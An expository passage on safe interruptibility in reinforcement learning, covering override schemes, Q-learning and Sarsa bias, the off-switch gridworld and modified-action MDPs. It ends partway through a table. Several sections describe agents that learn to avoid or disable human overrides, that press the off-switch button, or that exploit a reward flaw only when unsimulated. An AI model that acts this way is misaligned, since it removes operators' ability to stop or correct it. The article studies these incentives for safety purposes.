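# Safe interruptibility and performance guarantees for learning agents

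## Learning agents, stops and overrides

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. It starts with little or no knowledge of how its surroundings respond, and its behaviour changes as data come in. People sometimes have to step in, or use what the agent has learned, before it has finished learning. An operator may need to take the controls from a robot that is rolling towards a staircase, and work on safe interruptibility is about whether people can do this repeatedly without spoiling what the robot learns. A hospital may have to treat today's patient with whatever treatment rule a learning program has reached so far. Work on performance guarantees concerns how far that rule can be from the best one, and how sure anyone can be of the answer.

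### The episodic Markov decision process

Most of the theory uses one mathematical model of a task, the episodic Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a horizon. In a course of treatment, for example, the state is the patient's condition at a visit, the action is the drug the doctor prescribes, and the reward is a number that measures how well the patient does until the next visit. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible condition at the next visit. They depend on the current condition, the current drug and perhaps the visit number, but not on earlier conditions or drugs. This is called the Markov property. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in an episode, here the number of visits. After H steps the episode ends and the agent starts again with a new patient.

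A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. The rule may also depend on the step, since a slow-acting drug that makes sense at the first visit may be pointless at the last. The return of a policy π is the expected sum of the rewards that it earns in an episode:

ρ(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

If ρ* is the best return that any policy can achieve, and the agent uses policy π_k in episode k, then the optimality gap of that episode is

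Δ_k = ρ* − ρ(π_k).

The gap compares averages, so a single good outcome is weak evidence that the gap is small. A patient can recover under a bad policy or deteriorate under the best one. The scale of the gap differs between papers. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) uses rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, so the gap can be as large as H. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) scales rewards so that the total for an episode is at most 1. In a task with 20 steps, a gap of 0.1 is 0.5% of the range on the 2017 scale and 10% on the 2023 scale.

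Someone who already knew the transition probabilities and rewards could use dynamic programming to compute the best policy without any learning. This method finds the best action in each state at the last step, then works backwards, adding to each immediate reward the value of acting well afterwards. With 10 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, there are 3¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but dynamic programming requires calculating only 300 values, one for each combination of state, action and step.

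A learning agent has to estimate these numbers from the episodes it runs. Because its data are random, any conclusion it draws from them can be wrong through bad luck. Theorists therefore state each guarantee with a small failure probability, δ, which is the maximum allowed chance that the guarantee is false. If δ is 0.05 and covers a whole run of learning, the guarantee fails at some point in at most one run in twenty, on average.

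### Why performance does not rise steadily

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy usually gets worse after some episodes. Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Policy Certificates* that even sharp drops are common, for example when an agent starts to explore a new part of the state space. This happens because the agent produces its own data, seeing what follows from the action it took but learning nothing direct about the actions it didn't take.

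The smallest task with this feature is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, or arms. It is a Markov decision process with one state and a horizon of one step, so an episode is a single pull and a policy is a choice of arm. In Foster and Rakhlin's version, one arm, which I will call the sure arm, always gives a reward of 1/2. The other, the risky arm, gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise.

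The risky arm has a return of 3/4, so it is the better one, and the sure arm has a gap of 1/4.

A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, the risky arm gives no reward on its first pull. Its average is then 0, against 1/2 for the sure arm, and the learner pulls the sure arm forever because those pulls yield no new data on the risky one. Over 1,000 episodes, it misses out on about 250 units of reward. The learner can also get stuck later if the risky arm's average falls below 1/2. If ties go to the risky arm, the total probability of getting stuck is 1/3.

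To avoid this, a learner has to explore, which means sometimes choosing actions it knows little about even when another action looks better. The crudest method is to act at random a fixed share of the time, say one time in ten. That is enough for a bandit, but it can fail badly in longer tasks. Foster and Rakhlin's example is a "combination lock", a chain of H states with two actions in each. One action leads to the next state and the other makes reward impossible for the rest of the episode, so the agent earns a reward only if it makes H correct choices in a row. With 20 steps, an agent that acts at random earns the reward about once in a million episodes.

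### Optimism

An optimistic algorithm explores more deliberately. It chooses the action whose value could plausibly be highest given the data, which in practice means an estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, trace the approach to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985 and give a very simple version, UCB1. After one pull of each arm, UCB1 scores every arm as

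average reward + √(2 ln n / m),

where n is the number of pulls so far and m is the number of pulls of that arm. It then pulls the arm with the higher score. The bonus shrinks as an arm's own data accumulate and grows slowly while the learner neglects it.

Suppose the risky arm gives no reward on its first pull, the case in which the greedy learner gets stuck. The first three rows below follow UCB1 from there. The last two resume after 100 pulls, assuming UCB1 has by then pulled the sure arm 25 times and the risky arm 75 times, winning 56 of the risky pulls.

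| Pulls so far | Score of sure arm | Score of risky arm | Next pull | Gap of that pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.677 | 1.177 | sure | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1.548 | 1.482 | sure | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1.461 | 1.665 | risky | 0 |
| 100 | 1.107 | 1.097 | sure | 1/4 |
| 101 | 1.096 | 1.097 | risky | 0 |

By the fifth pull, the bonus has brought the learner back to the arm that a greedy learner would have abandoned. The drawback appears in the fourth row, after 100 pulls. The averages already clearly favour the risky arm, but UCB1 returns to the sure arm because it has less data on that arm. Anyone who stopped the program then and kept its next choice would get the worse arm, while stopping one pull later would give the better one. UCB1 picks the worse arm less often over time but never stops doing so, because an arm's bonus keeps growing while it goes unpulled.

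An optimistic learner keeps an interval for each arm's return and pulls the arm whose interval reaches highest. If every interval contains its arm's true return, the best arm's return is at most the top of its own interval, which is no higher than the top of the chosen arm's interval. The chosen arm's return is at least the bottom of its interval, so its gap is at most the interval's width. The gap can therefore be large only when the interval is wide, and in that case the pull helps to narrow it.

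This argument requires the intervals to be correct. For A arms and T pulls in all, Foster and Rakhlin extend each interval by √(2 ln(2T²A/δ) / m) on either side of the average, where m is the number of pulls of that arm. All the intervals then hold at once, throughout the run, with probability at least 1 − δ. For two arms, 1,000 pulls in all and δ = 0.05, an arm with 100 pulls has a margin of 0.60. Cutting δ to 0.005 raises the margin only to 0.64, while halving the margin takes four times as many pulls of that arm. A margin of 0.60 is too wide to separate two arms whose returns differ by 1/4, so a learner can choose well long before it has enough data to prove that it is doing so.

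In a task with several steps, an optimistic algorithm adds bonuses to its estimates for each state and action, then runs dynamic programming backward on the inflated estimates. A high value for an untried action late in the episode therefore raises the value of the earlier actions that lead to it. On the combination lock, an agent that knows actions have fixed results rules out one wrong action with each failed episode, so it opens a 20-step lock within 21 episodes. Real tasks are noisier and need more data, but Foster and Rakhlin show that optimism keeps the total loss polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, whereas random exploration can make it exponential in the number of steps.

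### Two meanings of interruption

The literature uses "interruption" for two different events. A stop ends learning or computation, and people then use the policy or answer that the program holds. Dann, Li and colleagues call some algorithms "anytime interruptable" in this sense, because a usable policy is available whenever the user halts the program. An override temporarily replaces the agent's actions with those of a human or a safety device, and learning continues. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses this second sense, describing an operator who presses a red button to make the agent follow a different policy for a while.

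An intervention is an override rather than a stop if the agent goes on learning afterwards, even if the machine physically halts. In Orseau and Armstrong's leading example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and when it rains a human shuts it down and carries it in. The robot then goes back to work and continues learning, so the shutdown is an override. Current guidance tends to group stops and overrides together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. This grouping is sensible for operators, but it combines problems that are separate in theory, because a mechanism that halts an agent reliably may still leave it with a poor policy, and an agent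 with an excellent policy may have learned it in spite of overrides or because of them.

Overrides raise the question of whether they distort what the agent learns. The bandit shows how they could. Suppose a supervisor cancels half of all pulls of the risky arm, a cancelled pull pays nothing, and the learner records the zero as a result of that arm. The arm's average then tends to 3/8 instead of 3/4, which is below the 1/2 of the sure arm, and the learner settles on the worse arm. If it leaves the cancelled pulls out of the average, the estimate still tends to 3/4. The supervisor does exactly the same thing in both cases. The difference lies in how the learner uses the data. (In longer tasks, leaving data out can itself introduce a bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn, so this remedy does not carry over automatically.)

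Calling the effect a distortion assumes that the task is correctly specified and that the override is not part of it. Orseau and Armstrong explicitly assume that the reward function is correct. Much work in robotics instead treats overrides as something to learn from. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots in the real world, describes an earlier system, HIL-SERL, that stores data from human takeovers and trains on it. There the human takes over partly to teach, so an override that didn't affect the policy would fail at that purpose. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), on drone navigation, distinguishes this use of overrides from safe interruptibility. It also cites an analysis of agents whose actions someone else modifies. Some of these agents ignore the modifications, while others change their behaviour to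 avoid those that reduce their reward, a difference that matters a good deal if the modification is a safety measure.

Stops raise a different question, which is how good the policy is at that moment and whether anyone can tell. The gap between the policy's expected return and the best achievable return is hidden while the agent learns. As Dann, Li and colleagues note, the algorithm observes only the rewards of an episode, which are one random sample of its policy's return. Even if the policy's expected return were known exactly, the gap would also depend on the best return, which may belong to a policy that the agent has hardly tried. The stuck greedy learner is an extreme case. Its estimate for its own arm is exact, but its estimate for the other arm is zero, so it appears to be acting optimally when the true gap is 1/4 in every episode. The standard guarantees do not show how large the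 gap is in the episode when a stop occurs, because regret bounds limit the sum of the gaps over many episodes and PAC bounds limit the number of episodes with a large gap.

Both questions become harder when context varies between episodes. Context is information the agent sees at the start of an episode, such as a patient's history, that affects the episode's rewards or dynamics.

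## Safe interruptibility: overrides that do not bias learning

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors, so its best policy is to go out. But it rains half the time, and the robot gets no reward for a trip when a human has to carry it in from the rain. After many such trips, its data greatly understate the reward for going out, and it may learn to stay indoors sorting boxes whatever the weather.

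The robot has calculated correctly. Its data could look the same if the door to the yard jammed half the time, and then it would be right to take the door into account. Orseau and Armstrong want a learner that takes account of the door but not of the human, and that acts as if no override will ever happen again. One reason is that people may override an agent during training but not once it is in use. More seriously, an agent that loses reward through overrides can learn to prevent them, for instance by disabling the button. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, describes safe interruptibility as one part of corrigibility. A corrigible agent helps its operators correct or replace it instead of resisting them.

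### Changing the policy instead of the task

Deleting every episode that contains an override can increase the bias it is meant to remove. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a small task in which this happens. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. The agent first chooses between actions a and b. Action b is worth γ/2. Action a is worth γ/3 on average and leads to a state from which the agent moves by chance to a better or a worse branch.

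Now suppose that an override occurs whenever the agent enters the worse branch. After the programmer deletes those episodes, the data contain only the better branch, and the estimate for a rises to 2γ/3. The agent switches to a, the worse action, and triggers more overrides. The bias can persist even if overrides occur with a constant probability slightly below 1.

Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent extra reward to make up for what it lost through an override. The 2016 paper leaves the data and the rewards alone and has the override act on the agent's policy. When a human carries the robot in, the human changes the robot's environment, because a trip outside can now end with being carried back. Under the proposed scheme, the button instead makes the robot temporarily follow a different policy, such as one that drives it back indoors. The robot's record then shows that it was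 outside, turned back and earned nothing. This would be true even without a human involved, since turning back earns nothing on a dry day either. The record no longer contains a trip on which the robot tried to fetch a box and failed.

The override therefore has to consist of actions that the agent could have taken itself. In an off-switch test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), the override holds the agent in one cell until the episode ends, whatever it tries to do, which makes the override part of the environment again.

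### The override scheme

Orseau and Armstrong describe an override by a trigger, a substitute policy and a bound on probability. The trigger, I, looks at the history h, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an override. It might be 1 when a sensor detects the edge of a cliff or an operator sends a signal, and 0 otherwise. The substitute policy, π_INT, chooses the actions during the override, such as stopping or backing away. The bound, θ_t, limits the probability that the agent obeys the trigger at step t. If π is the agent's own policy, the agent takes action a with probability

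π_θ(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + [1 − θ_t I(h)] π(a | h).

Suppose that at the cliff edge the agent's own policy drives forward with probability 0.8, the substitute policy always reverses, the trigger is 1 and θ is 0.9. The agent then drives forward with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

θ is the probability that the agent follows the substitute policy once someone has pressed the button, not the probability that someone presses it. Orseau and Armstrong count θ as part of the agent. With θ at 0.9, the agent ignores one press in ten. The agent makes a new random draw at every step, so an operator who keeps pressing will usually succeed soon, but this is still an odd property for an emergency control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop, and an operator would presumably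 expect such a mechanism to work every time.

### What the agent has to learn

The theory does not need episodes. An agent may run forever without starting again, so its performance has to be measured from wherever it happens to be. Let V^π(h) be the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the agent follows policy π from history h onwards, and let V*(h) be the largest value that any policy could achieve from the same history. The optimality gap at step t is then

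g_t = V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t).

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) used this gap to define two standards for a learner. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if g_t tends to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap, (g_1 + … + g_t)/t, tends to 0 with probability 1 in every such environment.

The weak standard allows serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains that, in a two-armed bandit, this standard requires the share of pulls that go to the better arm to tend to 1. The strong standard requires the probability of choosing the better arm on the next pull to tend to 1. UCB1 meets only the weak standard because it never stops returning to the worse arm, though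 it does so less and less often.

Both standards compare policies from the position the agent has reached, so an irreversible mistake does not count against the agent afterwards. If a robot drives into a ditch it can never leave, its gap is 0 from then on, because the best policy cannot leave the ditch either. Lattimore and Hutter think this is unavoidable for learners in environments with permanent traps.

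Safe interruptibility applies the same comparison to an agent that has learned under overrides. The policy π_θ generates the history, so the data include the forced actions. At each step t, we assume that overrides stop permanently and measure the gap between the agent's own policy π and the best policy from that point. Orseau and Armstrong call π safely interruptible if, for any trigger and any substitute policy, there is a schedule of θ_t tending to 1 under which this gap tends to zero. The strong version of the definition requires this of the gap itself, and the weak version requires it only of the gap's average over time.

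The definition allows overrides to bias the agent temporarily, as long as the bias fades. It concerns the agent's policy, not the reward the agent collects while overrides continue. An agent would meet the definition trivially if it knew the best policy from the start, or if it finished learning before anyone could override it. The definition is harder to meet when people override the agent while it is still learning.

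### Why the agent must sometimes ignore the button

If θ equals 1 and the trigger always fires in some state, the agent never takes its own action there. A robot that the operator always turns back at the door never learns the value of going into the yard, so its data can't correct a wrong estimate. The convergence theorems behind safe interruptibility require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. But operators also want interruptions to work reliably, so θ has to approach 1, and the remaining question is how quickly it can do so while still meeting this requirement.

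Orseau and Armstrong answer this for ε-greedy learners, which choose an action at random with probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. Consider a state with m actions in which the trigger always fires. The agent tries a given action as an experiment with probability ε(1 − θ)/m per visit. Both ε and 1 − θ have to shrink to 0, the former so that the agent ends up acting on what it knows, the latter so that it ends up obeying. If they shrink too fast, the experiments run out. One schedule that works depends on n, the number of visits to the state so far:

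ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n,

where c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. The probability of an experiment with a given action is then cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, and by a standard result, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent tries the action infinitely often. There is little room to spare. If 1 − θ shrank like 1/n with the same ε, the corresponding sum would be finite and the agent could stop trying some actions altogether.

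The other schedule depends on the time step t instead of visit counts, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. In the table, both constants are 1 and there are two actions. The last column shows how many times, under the visit-based schedule, the agent tries an action that neither the substitute policy nor its own current estimates favour.

| Visits (n) or steps (t) | θ, schedule by visits | θ, schedule by clock | Expected experiments so far |
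|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.783 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.891 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.928 | 7.2 |

The agent experiments with the neglected action about seven times in a million visits. On the clock schedule, θ reaches 0.99 only after e¹⁰⁰ steps (more than 10⁴³). Setting c′ to 0.1 reduces this to about 22,000 steps but makes experiments in the overridden state ten times rarer at any given step.

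These figures describe a worst case. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues use similar schedules for several agents in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They point out that such slow schedules allow for an operator who tries to override at every step, and that faster ones may be enough in practice. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could grow faster while preserving some guarantee of convergence.

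### An agent that avoids its overrides

Exploration is not sufficient, because an agent that knows its environment perfectly can still fail the definition if it tries to maximise the reward it will actually collect with overrides in force. Orseau and Armstrong prove this using a task with two states, s1 and s2, and a discount factor of 0.5. In s1, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s2, while action b gives 0.9 and leaves the agent in s1. In s2, a gives 1 and b gives 0. Overrides occur only in s2, where they force the agent to take b.

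Without overrides, the best policy is to take a every time, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. With overrides, the first action still pays 1, but the second pays 1 only with probability 1 − θ. Even if every later action paid in full, the total would be

1 + 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − θ/2.

At θ = 0.5 this is 1.75. The true value is lower because later overrides also reduce the reward, and it stays below 1.75 for any larger θ.

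An agent that always takes b in s1 earns 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. So once θ is at least 0.5, an agent that counts the overrides prefers b. It never enters s2, so it is never overridden. Compared with the best policy without overrides, its gap is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at every step, so it fails even the weak standard.

By the usual standard of reinforcement learning, this agent does well. It collects a reward of 1.8, while a safely interruptible agent would collect less than 1.75. Safe interruptibility therefore reduces the operator's reward for as long as the overrides continue, but the agent does not avoid the places where people can intervene.

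### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that differ in one term, and this term decides whether overrides bias them. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each state and action. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Each algorithm then moves the estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × target,

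where α is a step size between 0 and 1. The targets are

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′;
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another one. Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random experiments. Without overrides, this difference disappears as ε shrinks, because the agent almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Both algorithms then converge to the best policy. Overrides, however, do not become rarer over time, because θ grows.

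The two-state task shows the effect in a single update. Suppose the table is already correct. Each state is worth 2 under the best policy. In s2, action a is therefore worth 2 and action b is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. In s1, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1.9. The agent takes a in s1, earns 1 and arrives in s2, where an override forces b.

| Algorithm | Next action in the target | Target for a in s1 |
|---|---|---|
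| Q-learning | a, the action with the highest estimate | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | b, the forced action | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Safe Sarsa | a, drawn from the agent's own policy | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |

Q-learning leaves the correct entry unchanged, while Sarsa pulls it towards 1.5. If overrides happen on half the visits, Sarsa's target averages 1.75, and repeated updates push the estimate for a below b's 1.9. The agent then prefers b and ends up with the policy worth 1.8. Letting θ rise towards 1 increases the bias, because the forced action then enters the target nearly every time.

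Q-learning keeps the overridden step and updates its estimate for b in s2 with the zero reward that followed. This update does no harm because the reward is a fact about the task. An override changes how often each action is taken, but not what follows from it. The estimates for earlier actions use the maximum value over the actions in the next state, so the forced choice does not enter them. Q-learning therefore avoids the bias that deleting episodes would introduce.

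Orseau and Armstrong's proof assumes a finite Markov decision process with bounded rewards, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The step sizes for each state and action must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, … do. If the agent also tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the overrides, earlier theorems imply that Q-learning's table converges with probability 1 to the one solution of

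Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)].

This equation does not contain the trigger, θ or the substitute policy. As ε goes to 0, the agent's own policy converges to choosing the best action according to Q*, so Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) later extended the result to action modifications that depend on the agent's whole policy.

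For Sarsa, the maximum in this equation gives way to

θ I(s′) E_INT[Q(s′, a′)] + [1 − θ I(s′)] max Q(s′, a′),

where E_INT averages over the actions of the substitute policy. The overrides are now part of what the table converges to, and the two-state task proves that the resulting policy can fail even the weak standard.

Safe Sarsa repairs Sarsa with a small change to the update target. When an override occurs, the agent executes the forced action, but the target uses a separate action a′ drawn from the agent's own policy. The agent need never take a′, which serves only to estimate how it would have continued without the override. The target no longer depends on θ, and with enough exploration Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense, like Q-learning. It still learns the value of the agent's own policy, so a learner can be safe in this respect without giving up on-policy estimates.

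### A learner for every computable environment

Finite Markov decision processes are a narrow class, so Orseau and Armstrong asked whether a far more general learner could be safely interruptible. Their 2016 paper adapts an agent by Lattimore and Hutter for deterministic computable environments. The natural candidate had been AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which plans optimally given a prior over all environments that a computer program could generate. However, Orseau had shown that AIXI eventually stops exploring, so it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal without additional exploration.

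This agent searches a fixed list of all such environments for the first one consistent with its history and follows the best policy for that environment. At step t, it also starts a burst of log t random actions with probability 1/t. With exploration this rare, θ could grow only as 1 − 1/log(log t), which is 0.62 after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong raise the probability of starting a burst to roughly 1/√t, so θ can grow as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which is 0.93 after a million steps. They also make the agent keep to one plan between bursts, which simplifies the proof.

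The agent only moves forward through the list as data rule out environments, and it can never pass the true one, so it settles on some entry in finite time. That entry might be false yet fit everything the agent has seen. If acting on it were worse than the best policy by some fixed amount for a lasting share of the time, a sequence of actions of limited length would reveal the error. Bursts eventually become long enough to contain such a sequence. The chance that a burst starts, is never overridden and happens to include the right actions is small, but it falls slowly enough that this occurs infinitely often. The data would then rule the entry out, which contradicts the assumption that the agent had settled on it. Since the bursts take up a vanishing share of the time, the agent is weakly safely interruptible.

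This agent is not computable. Lattimore and Hutter prove that every computable policy fails in some computable environment, since one can always build an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. They also prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal across this class, under any computable form of discounting. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) later presented an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable probabilistic environments. It has a bounded horizon and explores more when it expects to learn more.

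Orseau and Armstrong present their agent as a counterexample to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's worry that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown would reduce its expected reward. The example shows that learning ability alone does not produce resistance, but the agent is indifferent because its models of the world leave out the overrides. An equally capable planner that included them would behave like the agent in the two-state task and take the 1.8.

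### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorems concern the limit of endless learning and give no bound at any finite time. If someone switches off the overrides after 10,000 steps, the theorems don't show how biased the policy still is or how far it is from the best one. The seven experiments in a million visits suggest that convergence could be very slow. Separate work on regret and PAC learning gives bounds for a finite number of episodes.

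The assumption that every state stays reachable is harder to accept, because it means that no mistake is permanent. Orseau and Armstrong suggest using an override to stop a robot before it does something irreversible, and one of their example triggers is a robot on the verge of a cliff. But the proof for Q-learning requires the robot to ignore the button at the cliff edge infinitely often and sometimes drive forward, and it assumes that the robot can always get back up after a fall.

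Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer reach the state of being destroyed. The result requires that no course of action in the true environment earns close to the maximum reward forever. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so any event that remains within its reach eventually happens. They propose instead an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to eventually do at least as well as the mentor. This weaker guarantee seems more useful for a robot near a real cliff.

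The guarantee also depends on a correct reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for speed, and its designers forgot to penalise collisions. An operator can override it before each collision, but a safely interruptible learner is designed not to learn from overrides, so it will keep planning the same route as if nobody will interrupt it. It also has no reason to protect the override button, and will drive over it if that is the fastest route.

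When several agents learn together, overriding one changes the environment the others learn from. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns that following too closely keeps the traffic moving, so Adam can no longer brake safely when there is snow on the road. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm does not prevent this.

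Orseau and Armstrong left two further cases open. One is the scheduled override, such as a shutdown for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The operator wants the agent to accept the shutdown but also prepare for it, for instance by not starting a job it would have to abandon halfway. An agent that acts as if no override will come cannot do this, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that the problem may need a completely different solution. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* reports a related difficulty in simulated drones whose policies rely on a memory of recent observations. Overrides at preset times raised the risk of collision after the drones regained control, apparently because the forced manoeuvres had altered that memory.

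The other open case is policy search, which adjusts a policy directly towards higher total reward instead of estimating the value of each action. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether all such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt have since shown that the simplest kind, which treats the task as a black box and keeps whichever policy collects the most reward, takes overrides into account.

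## Which learning algorithms ignore overrides

Q-learning, which is off-policy, ignores overrides, and ordinary Sarsa, which is on-policy, does not. However, at least one on-policy algorithm ignores overrides as completely as Q-learning does, so being on-policy or off-policy does not determine whether an algorithm ignores them. An early experiment had seemed to suggest that it does, before later work found this on-policy algorithm.

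### The off-switch test

Leike and colleagues tested agents in a small grid that represents a warehouse. The agent walks through a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of triggering an interruption, which holds the agent there until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable the interruption by first stepping on a button, but the detour loses it about 4 points.

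Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps. An agent that leaves the button alone scores 40 in half its episodes and −100 in the other half, an average of −30. An agent that presses the button scores 36 every time, so pressing it earns much more reward. The designers wanted agents to leave the button alone, and they kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts only episodes without an interruption. On that score, the direct route earns 40 and the detour to the button earns 36.

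The team trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks instead of tables, for a million steps each. They ran each agent 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C, the on-policy agent, tended to be unstable. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not.

Rainbow's result depended on a small change to its code. The interruption replaces the agent's move, such as "left", with "up", which leaves it in the same cell. The change made Rainbow record "up" as its action. If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that moving left from that cell often fails, as if the interruption were part of the warehouse.

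### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt analysed the problem with a more general model, the modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the agent's chosen action is the one that happens. The new model adds a function,

P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without interference, this is just π(a | s).

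The function depends on the whole policy, so it can describe a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other situations before letting it act. It also covers changes not meant as supervision, such as those caused by a damaged motor or by compressing a policy to fit on small hardware.

When an agent can be overridden, the policy its algorithm chooses can differ from the policy the agent carries out. Langlois and Everitt call these the virtual policy and the empirical policy. Standard algorithms pursue different objectives that all lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process. When the virtual and empirical policies differ, these objectives can lead to different behaviour.

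| Objective | Example | Treatment of modifications |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total reward received | Evolution strategies | Takes all of them into account |
| Bellman optimality: use the best next action in the target | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Policy value with the chosen next action | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them |
| Policy value with the executed next action | Empirical Sarsa | Takes future ones into account, but not the current one |

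Evolution strategies are a form of black-box policy search. They try out random variations of a policy and move towards those that earn more.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, ignore any modification for the same reason they ignore overrides. Their targets do not depend on the next action the agent carries out, so P_A drops out of their equations. Both still need enough exploration, which random actions cannot ensure if a modification blocks some action completely.

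Empirical Sarsa learns from the action that actually happened, so its estimates correctly predict what will follow if the modifications continue. But it then picks the action with the highest estimate as if nothing could modify that choice, which can leave it without any stable policy. Langlois and Everitt give an example with a discount factor of 0.9 and three actions. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with a reward of −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. A supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. If the agent always takes action 1, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should switch to it. Once it has switched completely, action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so it should switch back. A policy that mixes the two isn't stable either, because action 3 then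 still has the higher value.

These results rule out the explanation that an algorithm's response to overrides depends on whether it is on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy but end up with different policies. The response depends instead on whether the consequences of modified actions enter the values that the algorithm assigns to earlier choices. This also fits the behaviour of A2C, which learned from the rewards of five executed steps at a time.

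Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent might work against its supervisor. It can steer towards states where overrides hinder it less, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to step in. Reward maximisation encourages both behaviours, Empirical Sarsa's objective encourages only the first, and the other two objectives encourage neither.

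This classification is based on causal diagrams, which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues later redrew in *Discovering Agents* (2022). The original diagram could suggest that the agent sees the modification before it acts, when it sees only the state. Kenton and colleagues also warn that one diagram can support different conclusions about incentives, depending on how people interpret it. The convergence proofs do not rely on the diagrams.

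### A supervisor who simulates the agent

Langlois and Everitt built a task to distinguish between the algorithms. The agent first chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and it gets its choice 90% of the time. It can then do the job properly, which earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, which earns 1 point more. If the agent ends up in reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, and the real agent loses 3 points.

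Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Preferred setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
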